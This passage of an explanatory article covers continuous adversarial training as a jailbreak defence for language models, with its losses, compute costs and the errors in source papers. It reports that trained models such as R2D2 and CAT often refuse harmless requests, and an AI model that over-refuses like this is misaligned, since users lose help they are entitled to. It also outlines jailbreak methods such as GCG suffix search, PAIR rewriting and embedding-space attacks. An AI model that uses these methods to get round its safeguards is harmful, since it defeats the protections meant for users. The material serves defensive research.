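# Continuous adversarial training as a jailbreak defence for large language models, and the in-context learning theory of why it works

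## Jailbreaks, adversarial training and the cost of searching over text

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) is a method of fine-tuning a large language model to keep refusing harmful requests when users try to get around its refusals. During training, an optimiser shifts the vectors that represent a harmful prompt until a harmful answer becomes likely, and the model learns to refuse anyway. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) published the algorithm in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* and found that it also made models more resistant to attacks in real text, although the training had used none. Fu and Wang (2026) proposed the first theory of this carry-over in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. Their theory is based on in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from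 examples in its prompt.

The more obvious defence is to train on real attack text. This partly works, but finding that text is so slow that it takes up most of the training time.

### Tokens, embeddings and the probability of an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary are the columns of the embedding matrix. Looking up a token's embedding is equivalent to multiplying this matrix by a "one-hot" vector, which has a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else, so the product is that token's column.

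Every layer after the embedding layer works on the embeddings, not the tokens. Someone who controls the model's internals can therefore feed it vectors that don't correspond to any token, which an ordinary user can't do because they can only type text.

The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the answer so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

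$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{|y|}p_\theta\left(y_i\mid x\oplus y_{1:(i-1)}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, θ is the model's adjustable parameters, and ⊕ joins two sequences end to end. An attacker holds θ fixed and looks for an x that makes a particular harmful answer probable, while a defender changes θ to make that answer improbable and a refusal probable.

### Jailbreaks that add a suffix and jailbreaks that reword the request

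Developers fine-tune chat models to refuse requests for things like malware or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply anyway. Fu and Wang divide jailbreaks into token-level attacks, which insert or change individual tokens, and prompt-level attacks, which reword the whole request.

The standard token-level attack is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG appends a suffix to the harmful request and repeatedly replaces tokens in the suffix to make a compliant answer more probable. The search requires access to the model's weights, though some suffixes found on open models also work on closed ones.

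Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), doesn't need access to the target model's weights. One language model rewrites the request, the target model answers, and a judge scores the result. After a failure, the first model receives the prompt, the answer and the score, and tries again. According to the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), PAIR finds jailbreaks within twenty queries, a more than 250-fold improvement on GCG.

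A useful defence has to work against both kinds of attack. GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish, and Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found that a simple filter for improbable text caught almost all of them. The filter also flagged 6% to 9% of harmless prompts. It would catch few of PAIR's prompts, because they are readable prose, and this is one reason to change the model itself.

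### How researchers measure robustness and usefulness

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. The ASR depends heavily on the method used to count successes. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) showed that under older methods, which searched the answer for set phrases, the length of the generated answer could change the ASR by up to 30%. The HarmBench benchmark fixes this length at 512 tokens. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 text and 110 involving images, and reserves 410 of them for testing.

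HarmBench also includes a judge, a Llama 2 13B chat model fine-tuned to decide whether an answer exhibits the requested behaviour. It agreed with human labels in about 93% of cases, compared with 88% for an earlier judge based on GPT-4. ASR measures willingness to comply more than real danger, because an answer counts as harmful if the model clearly tried to comply. Malware code with bugs, for example, still counts as a successful attack.

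HarmBench was still in use in 2026. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes that its contextual requests, which place the harmful aim in a realistic situation, succeed considerably more often. Fu and Wang use HarmBench's judge on 100 requests, half from HarmBench and half from an older set called AdvBench, and run each jailbreak prompt five times. Xhonneux and colleagues used only 40 requests to save computation. With 40 requests, each one changes the ASR by 2.5 percentage points, so small gaps between defences mean little.

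A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so studies of CAT also report utility, or performance on ordinary tasks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions across many academic and professional subjects. ARC-E and ARC-C are the easy and challenging parts of a set of school science questions. MT-Bench tests open conversation, with a language model as grader. Xhonneux and colleagues added their own set, Harmless, which has 40 innocent requests in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's harmful ones, and counted the refusals by hand. Fu and Wang instead use AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. A judge model compares each answer with one from an older reference model, and the win rate is corrected for the advantage of longer answers, so that 50% means the two models are equally good.

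### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means training on inputs altered, during training, to make the current model fail. The idea comes from image classification, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

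$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;A(\theta,x,y),\qquad A(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in S}\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

In this formula, x is an image from the data distribution D, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, which is high when the network gets the label wrong. The perturbation δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. A is the highest loss that any change in S can cause.

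The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change to a given image that does the most damage to the network's performance. The outer minimisation is the defender's problem of adjusting the parameters θ so that even the worst change does little damage. Training alternates between the two. Each update to θ changes the network and may change which perturbation is worst, so the attack has to start again at every training step, which multiplies the compute needed for one attack by the number of steps.

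If the value of the full expression is close to zero, no permitted change can fool the network. This guarantee depends on solving the inner problem, which in practice cannot be solved exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD moves the perturbation a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back if it has left the permitted set, and repeats. Because PGD could easily get stuck at a poor local peak, they tested it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

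The trained networks were still far from immune. Against the strongest attacks in the study, their accuracy was above 89% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

### Why the inner search is cheap for images and expensive for text

Pixel values vary continuously, so an attacker can use a gradient to work out how to change all of them at once. Jain and colleagues estimate that a workable attack on an image classifier takes one to five gradient computations, and even strong adversarial training schemes use fewer than ten per training step.

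Tokens are discrete, so a small step along the gradient leads to a vector that no text can produce. GCG uses gradients only to guide its choice of which tokens to swap, and then has to run the model on many candidate suffixes to find which swaps help. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible 20-token suffixes. Jain and colleagues describe a standard GCG run as optimising a suffix of that length over 500 steps, using 513,000 model evaluations spread over two models. They estimate that such attacks require five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision.

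Image attacks and jailbreaks also differ in which changes are allowed. In the image setting, S contains small changes that leave the meaning of the picture intact. A jailbreaker can use any text that fits in the model's input, since nobody inspects the prompt for suspicious edits. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training against small perturbations makes a network smooth, meaning that small changes to its input have little effect on its output, while training against jailbreaks restricts what the network will output at all. CAT fits neither category neatly, because it trains on small perturbations but is meant to stop unrestricted ones.

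Jain and colleagues tried to avoid the computation that the search requires. They fine-tuned LLaMA-1-7B, an early open model, on ordinary instructions mixed with harmful prompts that people had written earlier to probe another system, with a refusal as the correct answer. Under attack, the ASR was 96% both with and without the harmful prompts. Starting from a model that had already learned to follow instructions brought it to 95%. A second variant also lowered the probability of the harmful answer, but the model broke down and repeated a single word for most prompts. The experiment is weak evidence against adversarial training itself, because the prompts were fixed in advance and not optimised against the model during training, so the inner maximisation was missing.

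### R2D2: keeping the suffixes between steps

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench, restored the inner maximisation. Xhonneux and colleagues call it the first adversarial training algorithm to improve a language model's robustness against a range of attacks. It is a discrete method, meaning its altered inputs are real token sequences.

GCG needs about 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor to produce a single attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. R2D2 attacks eight prompts at each of 500 training steps, so running GCG from scratch each time would take more than 1,300 processor-hours. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with the harmful answer it is meant to elicit. At every training step, the algorithm draws eight prompts from the pool, improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model,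 updates the model, and puts the improved prompts back. The model changes only slightly between steps, so an old suffix is a good starting point for a new one. Every 50 steps, the algorithm resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes from becoming too alike.

The update to the model combines three losses:

- The away loss makes the harmful answer less likely in response to the attacked prompt, in direct opposition to GCG.
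- The toward loss makes a fixed refusal more likely in response to the same prompt.
- The utility loss is ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations, so that the model does not forget how to be helpful.

The authors trained the base version of Mistral 7B this way. GCG succeeded against the resulting model, R2D2, 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version, which had been the most robust open models. Averaged over all the attacks in HarmBench, however, both Llama models did better than R2D2. The gains were smallest against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, which suggests that the model had partly learned to resist one style of attack. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, slightly below the 6.5 of Mistral's own chat model, but Xhonneux and colleagues later found that it refused many harmless requests. Despite the reuse of suffixes, training still took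 a lot of compute.

### Embedding perturbations before chat models

Perturbing word embeddings takes less computation than searching over text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) used this method in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* because one-hot vectors do not admit infinitesimal changes. They ruled out any use in security, since a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker would presumably have no access to the embedding layer. They wanted classifiers that overfit less, and a version of the method reduced the error rate on a benchmark of film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. A model can make perturbations of a fixed size harmless by learning very long embedding vectors, so they normalised the embeddings to prevent this.

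Two methods from 2019 applied the idea to BERT and its relatives, transformer models that classify text rather than converse. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) runs several PGD steps on the embeddings of each training sentence. Each step computes the gradient for the embeddings, and the same pass through the network gives the gradient for the parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB accumulates the parameter gradients over the steps and updates the model once at the end. It raised BERT-base's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty for the largest change in the model's output that a small shift of the embeddings could cause. It helped most where data were scarce. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2%.

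FreeLB is still used occasionally. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system for a logical reasoning competition that used FreeLB in a smaller model but dropped it from a larger one because the repeated passes multiplied the training time. Even with these passes, FreeLB requires far less computation than GCG.

Zhu and colleagues called the embedding adversary in FreeLB "strictly stronger" than one confined to text, because it can make changes that no choice of words could. But it can only move each embedding a short distance and cannot add tokens, whereas a GCG suffix adds twenty tokens and a PAIR prompt replaces the whole request. A model that withstands every such embedding attack could therefore still fail against these jailbreaks, which don't have to stay close to the original prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues nevertheless used embedding perturbations for defence. They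 kept the three-part structure of R2D2's loss and replaced the search for suffixes with a search for vectors.

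## Searching for perturbations in embedding space

Each training step of CAT first uses a harmful prompt x, a target harmful answer ŷ and the model's current parameters θ to search for small perturbations of the prompt's embeddings that make ŷ more probable. The model then trains on the perturbed embeddings. Each step runs a new search, so CAT does not need a pool of saved attacks like R2D2's.

### The constraint and the update

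A prompt of n tokens becomes n embeddings, each a vector of k numbers. The attack adds a shift δᵢ to the i-th embedding and leaves the number of tokens unchanged. It tries to solve

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_1\|_2,\dots,\|\delta_n\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\log p_\theta\left(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta\right)$$

where E(x) is the sequence of embeddings and the double bars mean ordinary Euclidean length. The number ε is the perturbation radius, the greatest length allowed for the shift of each token embedding. Because the limit applies to each token separately, the attack may move every token by the full ε at the same time.

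The search aims for one particular harmful answer, whereas most attacks on image classifiers only need to cause an error. Xhonneux and colleagues considered searching instead for the shift that makes the refusal least likely, or running both searches and using each result in a different part of the training loss. They left these options for future work, noting that two searches would take more computation.

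The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to raise the log-probability of ŷ. One forward pass through the model computes the probability of ŷ. One backward pass then gives a gradient for every embedding in the prompt, which is the direction in which a small shift of that embedding raises the log-probability fastest. Xhonneux and colleagues use only the signs of the gradient's coordinates:

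$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^{t})\right)$$

Each coordinate moves up or down by the step size α, regardless of the size of its gradient. The printed formula omits the projection that the constraint requires whenever a shift grows longer than ε. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) used such signed updates to attack open models and recover knowledge they had supposedly unlearned. The researchers wanted the worst possible behaviour, so they set no limit on the size of the perturbation.

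Fu and Wang keep the gradient's direction and discard only its length. With gᵢ for the gradient at token i and η for the step size, their update is

$$\delta_i^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\left[\delta_i^{t}+\eta\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2}\right],\qquad \Pi_\varepsilon(v)=v\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|v\|_2}\right)$$

The projection Π leaves a short vector alone and shrinks a long one to length ε without turning it.

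A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose a token has the embedding (0.60, 0.80), ε is 0.10, and the gradient at the start is (0.24, −0.07), which has length 0.25. Both methods start from a shift of zero and use a step size of 0.08.

| | Signed update | Normalised update |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, −1) | (0.96, −0.28) |
| Shift after one step | (0.080, −0.080) | (0.077, −0.022) |
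| Length of the shift | 0.113 | 0.080 |
| Shift after projection | (0.071, −0.071) | (0.077, −0.022) |

The signed step changes both coordinates by the same amount, although the second coordinate's gradient is less than a third as large as the first's. It also overshoots the radius, so the projection shortens it. The normalised step stays within the radius. Suppose the gradient at the new point is (0.15, 0.20). A second normalised step adds (0.048, 0.064), which brings the total shift to (0.125, 0.042), whose length is 0.132. The projection scales this down to (0.095, 0.032), so the perturbed embedding is (0.695, 0.832).

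When the limit is on Euclidean length, the gradient is the most efficient direction. In the example, a shift of length 0.10 along the first gradient raises the log-probability by about 0.025, compared with about 0.022 for a shift of the same length in the signed direction.

The step sizes in the two papers are not directly comparable, because a normalised step has length η, while a signed step changes all k coordinates by α and so has length α√k. Xhonneux and colleagues use α = 0.0001 for Mistral 7B, whose embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, so each step has length 0.0064. Fu and Wang take ten steps of length 0.01 within a radius of 0.05. Five steps in a constant direction bring a shift to the edge of its permitted ball, and the remaining five can only move it along the edge.

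### Choosing the radius

Models differ in the typical length of their embeddings, so a shift that is large for one model may be negligible for another. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore express ε as a fraction of the average embedding length. At 0.05, each token's embedding can move by up to 5% of that average. They use 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and 0.075 for Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on Mistral.

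The paper contradicts itself about ε for the two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini. The main text gives 0.1 for both, but the appendix lists 0.3 for both under CAT. The settings for CAPO, a variant with a different loss that needs no harmless data, are 0.1 for Gemma and 0.05 for Phi-3-mini. The main text's value therefore matches only one of the four runs on these models, and someone using it to reproduce the CAT results could get the attack's strength wrong by a factor of three.

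Fu and Wang set ε to 0.05 for all six of their models and do not mention scaling it by embedding length. If ε is an absolute distance, the same value gives a different relative perturbation strength in each model. Training could also weaken the perturbation by lengthening the embeddings, a problem that Miyato and colleagues fixed. Fu and Wang do train the embedding layer, although their 60 updates leave little time for the embeddings to lengthen. They also varied ε between 0 and 0.1 to see how it affects robustness and usefulness, a trade-off that matters for their modification of CAT.

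### Ten steps or one

Both groups run ten steps per attack. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a single step of size ε, which takes the perturbation to the edge of the permitted ball. When they trained Gemma 2B this way with CAPO, GCG's success rate was 62.5 percentage points lower than on the original model.

Ten-step CAPO lowered the same rate by 52.5 points, from 70% to 17.5%. The one-step version did better against GCG, but the difference is four of the 40 test requests. It also reduced usefulness slightly more, with MMLU falling by 2.5 points instead of 1.4 and ARC-E by 4.6 instead of 2.6. Because attacks take a lot of compute, the one-step model was tested only against GCG, so its resistance to reworded requests is unknown.

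*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) also found little benefit from extra steps, although it perturbs embeddings for a different purpose, to help Llama 3.2 3B learn several tasks in sequence without forgetting the earlier ones. Average performance was 55.90 with one PGD step and 55.94 with ten, compared with 55.14 with random shifts and 55.21 without any perturbation. The differences are small, but they suggest that a shift is useful because of its direction, and that one gradient is often enough to find a good direction.

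A weak search could make a trained model look more robust than it is. For example, training might flatten the gradients so that PGD no longer finds harmful shifts that still exist. Xhonneux and colleagues tested for this by removing the limit ε on the size of the shifts and attacking their trained models again. The attack drove the loss on the harmful answer to zero for every model, which showed that the gradients still led to harmful answers and that the models were robust only to small shifts.

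### How much computation the search saves

Xhonneux and colleagues measure computation by the total number of forward and backward passes through the model. A ten-step attack in CAT takes ten of each, or 20 in total. One step of GCG takes 513 forward passes and one backward pass, so R2D2's five steps per prompt take 5 × 513 + 5 = 2,570 passes, or 128.5 times as many as CAT.

R2D2 uses the 2,570 passes to refresh a suffix saved from earlier training steps. A new 500-step GCG attack would take about 257,000 passes, nearly 13,000 times as many as CAT needs.

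To get the cost of a whole training run, the authors count one pass in each direction for every harmless example, two for every harmful prompt (one for the refusal and one for the harmful answer), and the passes of the attack. For CAT, this gives

$$2\times(54+2\cdot 8+8\cdot 10)\times 780=234{,}000$$

In this calculation, 54 is the number of harmless examples per update, 8 the number of harmful prompts, 10 the number of attack steps and 780 the number of updates. The 54 seems to be an error, since a batch of 64 with 8 harmful prompts leaves 56. Using 56 raises the total to 237,120.

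| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to attack one prompt | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Prompts attacked per update | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Batch size | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes for the whole training | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| R2D2's total as a multiple | 1 | 708 | 299.5 |
| Seconds per update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The paper's headline claim is that continuous adversarial training needs 299 times less computation than R2D2, which is the ratio for CAPO. The ratio for CAT is about 708, or 699 with the corrected batch. CAPO needs more computation than CAT, even though it makes fewer updates, because every example in its batch is a harmful prompt that needs an attack.

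The ratios combine the computation needed for the search with the length of the training. R2D2 attacks 64,000 prompts in this calculation, and CAT attacks 6,240. If R2D2 kept its batches and its 2,000 updates but used CAT's search, it would need 2,432,000 passes, 68 times fewer than with GCG. CAT's shorter schedule and smaller batches explain the remaining factor of about ten.

R2D2's schedule is uncertain. Xhonneux and colleagues took the batch size from its code repository, but in the published description R2D2 attacks eight prompts at each of 500 steps, or 4,000 in total. On those figures, the search takes about 10.3 million passes, only 44 times as many as CAT's whole training.

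The reported times raise similar doubts. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,567.8 seconds per R2D2 update with Mistral 7B on one A100 processor, so 2,000 updates would take 871 hours. R2D2's original reported training time was 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 processor-hours. Xhonneux and colleagues also give the same 3.2 seconds per update for CAT and CAPO, although a CAPO update takes about five times as many passes. CAPO's shorter text limit, 128 tokens instead of 256, can explain only part of this discrepancy.

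Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) retrained CAT for *MixAT*, a method that adds real jailbreak prompts to the continuous search. On Zephyr 7B, CAT took 6 hours and 40 minutes on two A100s, at an estimated cost of $20. They estimated that R2D2 would cost $192, just under ten times as much, based on the 16 hours its creators reported. Fu and Wang needed 933 seconds for 60 updates of Mistral 7B, or about 16 seconds per update, and less than 17 minutes for each of their models.

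Counting passes leaves out much of what determines these times. It treats a forward and a backward pass as equal work, and it ignores the length of the text and how well an implementation uses the processor. GCG can evaluate its candidates in parallel, for instance, while CAT must run its ten steps one after another. CAT also saves memory by storing the model's weights at 4-bit precision and training only small added matrices (LoRA). CAT needs much less compute than R2D2 in every comparison, but the reduction could be anywhere from about tenfold to several hundredfold, depending on the schedule and the implementation.

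With a one-step attack, a CAPO run would need 138,240 passes, a quarter of the original number. A CAT run would still need about half of its original number, because most of the examples in its batches are harmless ones that it never attacks.

Later work has mostly kept the search unchanged. For example, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces WARDEN, which gives difficult adversarial examples more weight in the loss but uses the same attack.

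### Vectors that match no token

The search saves computation because the perturbed embeddings it finds don't have to be ones that text could produce. Dékány and colleagues note that a perturbed embedding generally doesn't correspond to any token.

Such a match is geometrically unlikely. Suppose two tokens have embeddings of average length and ε is 5% of that length. The shift can move one embedding onto the other only if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.99875, so they must point in almost the same direction. Embeddings of two unrelated tokens at right angles are 1.41 average lengths apart, or about 28 times ε.

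A perturbed embedding might lie closer to another token's embedding than to its original one. This is impossible if the two tokens' embeddings are more than 2ε apart, because a shift of at most ε cannot reach the midpoint between them. Whether it can happen therefore depends on how far each token's embedding is from its nearest neighbour.

The most relevant measurement comes from *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, which perturbed prompts from six tasks with ε = 0.1 and then replaced each embedding with the token whose embedding had the most similar direction. This recovered the original token every time, and the next most similar token was at least 0.073 lower in cosine similarity. If the two tokens' embeddings have similar lengths, they are roughly 38% of an embedding's length apart.

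At that distance, a radius of 5% is far too small to confuse one token with another. A radius of 30%, the larger of the two values for Gemma and Phi-3-mini, could sometimes cross the midpoint, so the contradiction in the paper by Xhonneux and colleagues also matters for the geometry. But the experiment is a weak test of CAT, because the average shift per token was between 0.0013 and 0.0075, much less than ε, whereas CAT lets every token move by the full radius. The experiment also covered only the tokens that occurred in the prompts.

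Measurements on smaller models also show wide gaps between tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a very small text model, to its nearest neighbour, measured as the largest difference in any one coordinate. The median was 0.106 and the minimum was 0.030, which is at least 15 times the perturbation radii of 0.001 to 0.002 used in the same study. These radii were chosen for a different purpose from CAT's and use a different measure of distance, so the ratio does not carry over directly to CAT.

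Some large models have tokens whose embeddings are very close together. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) plots the distances between all pairs of tokens in several models. The Euclidean distances extend down to zero for Llama, but cluster around a typical value for Pythia, another family of open models. The near-duplicates in Llama may be tokens so rare in the training data that their embeddings hardly changed from their initial values. A small perturbation could turn one of these embeddings into that of another token, but the two are so similar that the swap would hardly change the model's behaviour.

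Replacing an adversarial vector with the nearest text tends to destroy its effect. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an attack that optimises a single embedding against a reasoning model. Replacing that embedding with its nearest tokens sharply raised the attack's loss and stopped the attack from working. The replacement also failed at every point tested along the line between two successful embeddings, because the distance to the nearest tokens was larger than the error the attack could tolerate. CAT's effectiveness therefore probably doesn't come from its perturbed prompts being close stand-ins for particular jailbreak texts.

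Distance alone is a poor guide to the strength of an attack. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares perturbation radii with the distances between words and their misspellings, synonyms and antonyms. In its small test model, the radius was well below the average distance between a word and its misspelling. The paper cautions against reading too much into this, because an embedding perturbation changes every position in the text, while swapping a token changes only one.

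In a 16-token prompt, shifting each embedding by 5% of the average embedding length gives a combined shift of only 20% of that length, one seventh of the distance covered by replacing a single token with an unrelated one. But a replacement must use the embedding of another token in the vocabulary, and most of the movement may not affect the harmful answer's probability. The search uses the gradient to choose the directions for all 16 shifts that raise this probability fastest, and the effects of small shifts add up. It can therefore find inputs that defeat the model without coming close to the embeddings of any other text.

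A search that takes little compute does not guarantee that training on the inputs it finds will help. *SecPO* (2026) tried a continuous search in training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model is asked to process. It added ten embeddings to the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B and optimised them, starting from common words such as "the" and "and", and varied their position and the number of search steps. It trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. All six configurations had a higher attack success rate (2.2% to 7.0%) than training on fixed attack text (1.8%), though that baseline left little room for improvement. CAT instead shifts the embeddings already in the prompt, and its loss trains the model directly on both the refusal and the harmful answer.

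## The training losses and their cost in usefulness

After the search finds a perturbation, CAT updates the model's weights to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely on the perturbed prompt. A model that refused everything would satisfy both aims, so training must also keep the model helpful. CAT uses harmless conversations for this, and CAPO uses a comparison with the original model. Both largely preserve scores on multiple-choice benchmarks, but CAT-trained models often refuse harmless requests.

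### The CAT objective

CAT minimises a weighted sum of the same three kinds of loss as R2D2:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)\sim D}\Big[\underbrace{-\alpha_t\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}_{\text{toward}}+\underbrace{\alpha_a\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}_{\text{away}}\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_u}\Big[\underbrace{-\alpha_u\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}_{\text{utility}}\Big]$$

The set D contains harmful prompts x from HarmBench's training data, each with a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The set D_u is UltraChat 200k, a collection of harmless conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues used the loss weights from R2D2, which are 0.5 for the toward and away losses and 1 for the utility loss. They used seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

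The toward and away losses compensate for each other's weaknesses. The away loss directly lowers the probability of the harmful answer that the attack targets. But a request has many possible harmful answers, so the away loss alone could just shift probability to another one. The toward loss shifts it to a safe answer instead.

R2D2 used a different away loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer. Its gradient with respect to log p is p/(1 − p), which is 0.43 when p is 0.3 but only 0.001 when p is 0.001, so the loss has little effect once the harmful answer is unlikely. CAT's away loss, log p, has the same gradient at every value of p. Xhonneux and colleagues tried the R2D2 loss and could not find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful. Their own loss worked better but needed an added limit on how far it could lower p.

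### Cut-offs for the adversarial losses

The away loss has no minimum, because log p keeps falling as p approaches zero. In preliminary experiments it tended to dominate training, and models that overfitted to it stopped answering harmless requests. The toward loss caused similar trouble. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore gave each of the two losses a cut-off c, below which only a thousandth of the gradient remains:

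$$L=\begin{cases}L' & \text{if } L'\ge c\\ 0.999\,c+0.001\,L' & \text{if } L'<c\end{cases}$$

Here L′ is the loss before the cut-off. The original paper prints the formula with the inequality reversed, and Fu and Wang repeat it. Taken literally, that version would almost stop training on the examples where the model still fails and put no limit on the others. The formula shown here matches the intended behaviour described in the original paper's appendix.

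The default cut-offs are 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss (−7.5 for Llama 2). These values make sense only if each loss is an average over the tokens of the answer. Suppose a model gives every token of a 20-token harmful answer a probability of 0.75. It would readily produce that answer, but the log-probability of the whole answer is −5.75, already past the −5 cut-off. As averages, the default cut-offs correspond to typical token probabilities of 61% for the refusal and 0.7% for the harmful answer.

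Fu and Wang found that these settings reduced usefulness too much, so they relaxed the cut-offs to 1.0 and −3.0, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 37% and 5%. With these cut-offs, training eases off sooner.

### CAPO and the reference model

Continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) runs the same search over embeddings but replaces the three losses with a single loss from identity preference optimisation (IPO). IPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred answer compared with a frozen copy of the original model. The loss is the squared difference between this shift and a fixed target, so it rises again if the shift goes past the target.

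In CAPO the refusal is the preferred answer:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)\sim D}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right],\qquad h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

The original model's parameters are θ₀, and β sets the target. With β = 0.25, the target is 2, so the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's probability must be e², or about 7.4, times as high in the model under attack as in the original model without an attack. Only the trained model receives the perturbed prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues found that training became unstable when they also perturbed the original model's prompt, at least with the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss.

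The published formula has a minus sign in front of the squared term, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* copies it. The sign is correct for DPO, because training maximises the expression after it, but with IPO's squared loss it would drive h away from the target.

The target lets CAPO train without harmless data. CAT's away loss always keeps falling as the harmful answer becomes less likely, even if the rest of the model suffers. CAPO's loss reaches its minimum at a limited distance from the original model, so minimising it doesn't keep pushing the model until it refuses everything. Xhonneux and colleagues describe this as implicitly minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

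Their experiments with Gemma 2B fit this explanation. When β was close to zero, which makes the target extremely large, the model scored about 25% on MMLU, the level of random guessing among four options. At β = 0.5, where the target is 1, it scored about 38%, close to the original model's 38.9%.

The protection is still indirect, because the loss uses no harmless prompts. The loss also constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer. If both probabilities halve, h does not change, and the lost probability can go to any other text.

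### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. To keep the arithmetic short, each answer is a single token. On the unperturbed prompt, the original model gives the refusal a probability of 0.40 and the harmful answer 0.05.

| | Start of training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the refusal under attack | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the harmful answer under attack | 0.30 | 0.001 |
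| Probability of the right answer to a harmless prompt | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Toward loss | 1.61 | 0.36, raised to 0.50 by the cut-off |
| Away loss | −1.20 | −6.91, raised to −5.00 by the cut-off |
| Utility loss | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| CAT total | 0.90 | −1.33 |
| CAPO's h (target 2) | −2.48 | 4.47 |
| CAPO loss | 20.1 | 6.1 |

CAT's total loss falls by more than 2 even though the model has become worse at the harmless task. Without the cut-offs, the later total would be −2.36. Reducing the harmful answer's probability by another factor of ten, to 0.0001, would still lower the total by 1.15, enough to offset a fall in the harmless answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.13. With the cut-offs, the same reduction lowers the total by only 0.001.

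CAPO's loss is also lower at the later stage, but the model has overshot the target, so the next updates would move it back towards its original behaviour. For example, the loss would be almost zero if the probabilities were 0.60 for the refusal and 0.01 for the harmful answer.

### Usefulness in the original tests

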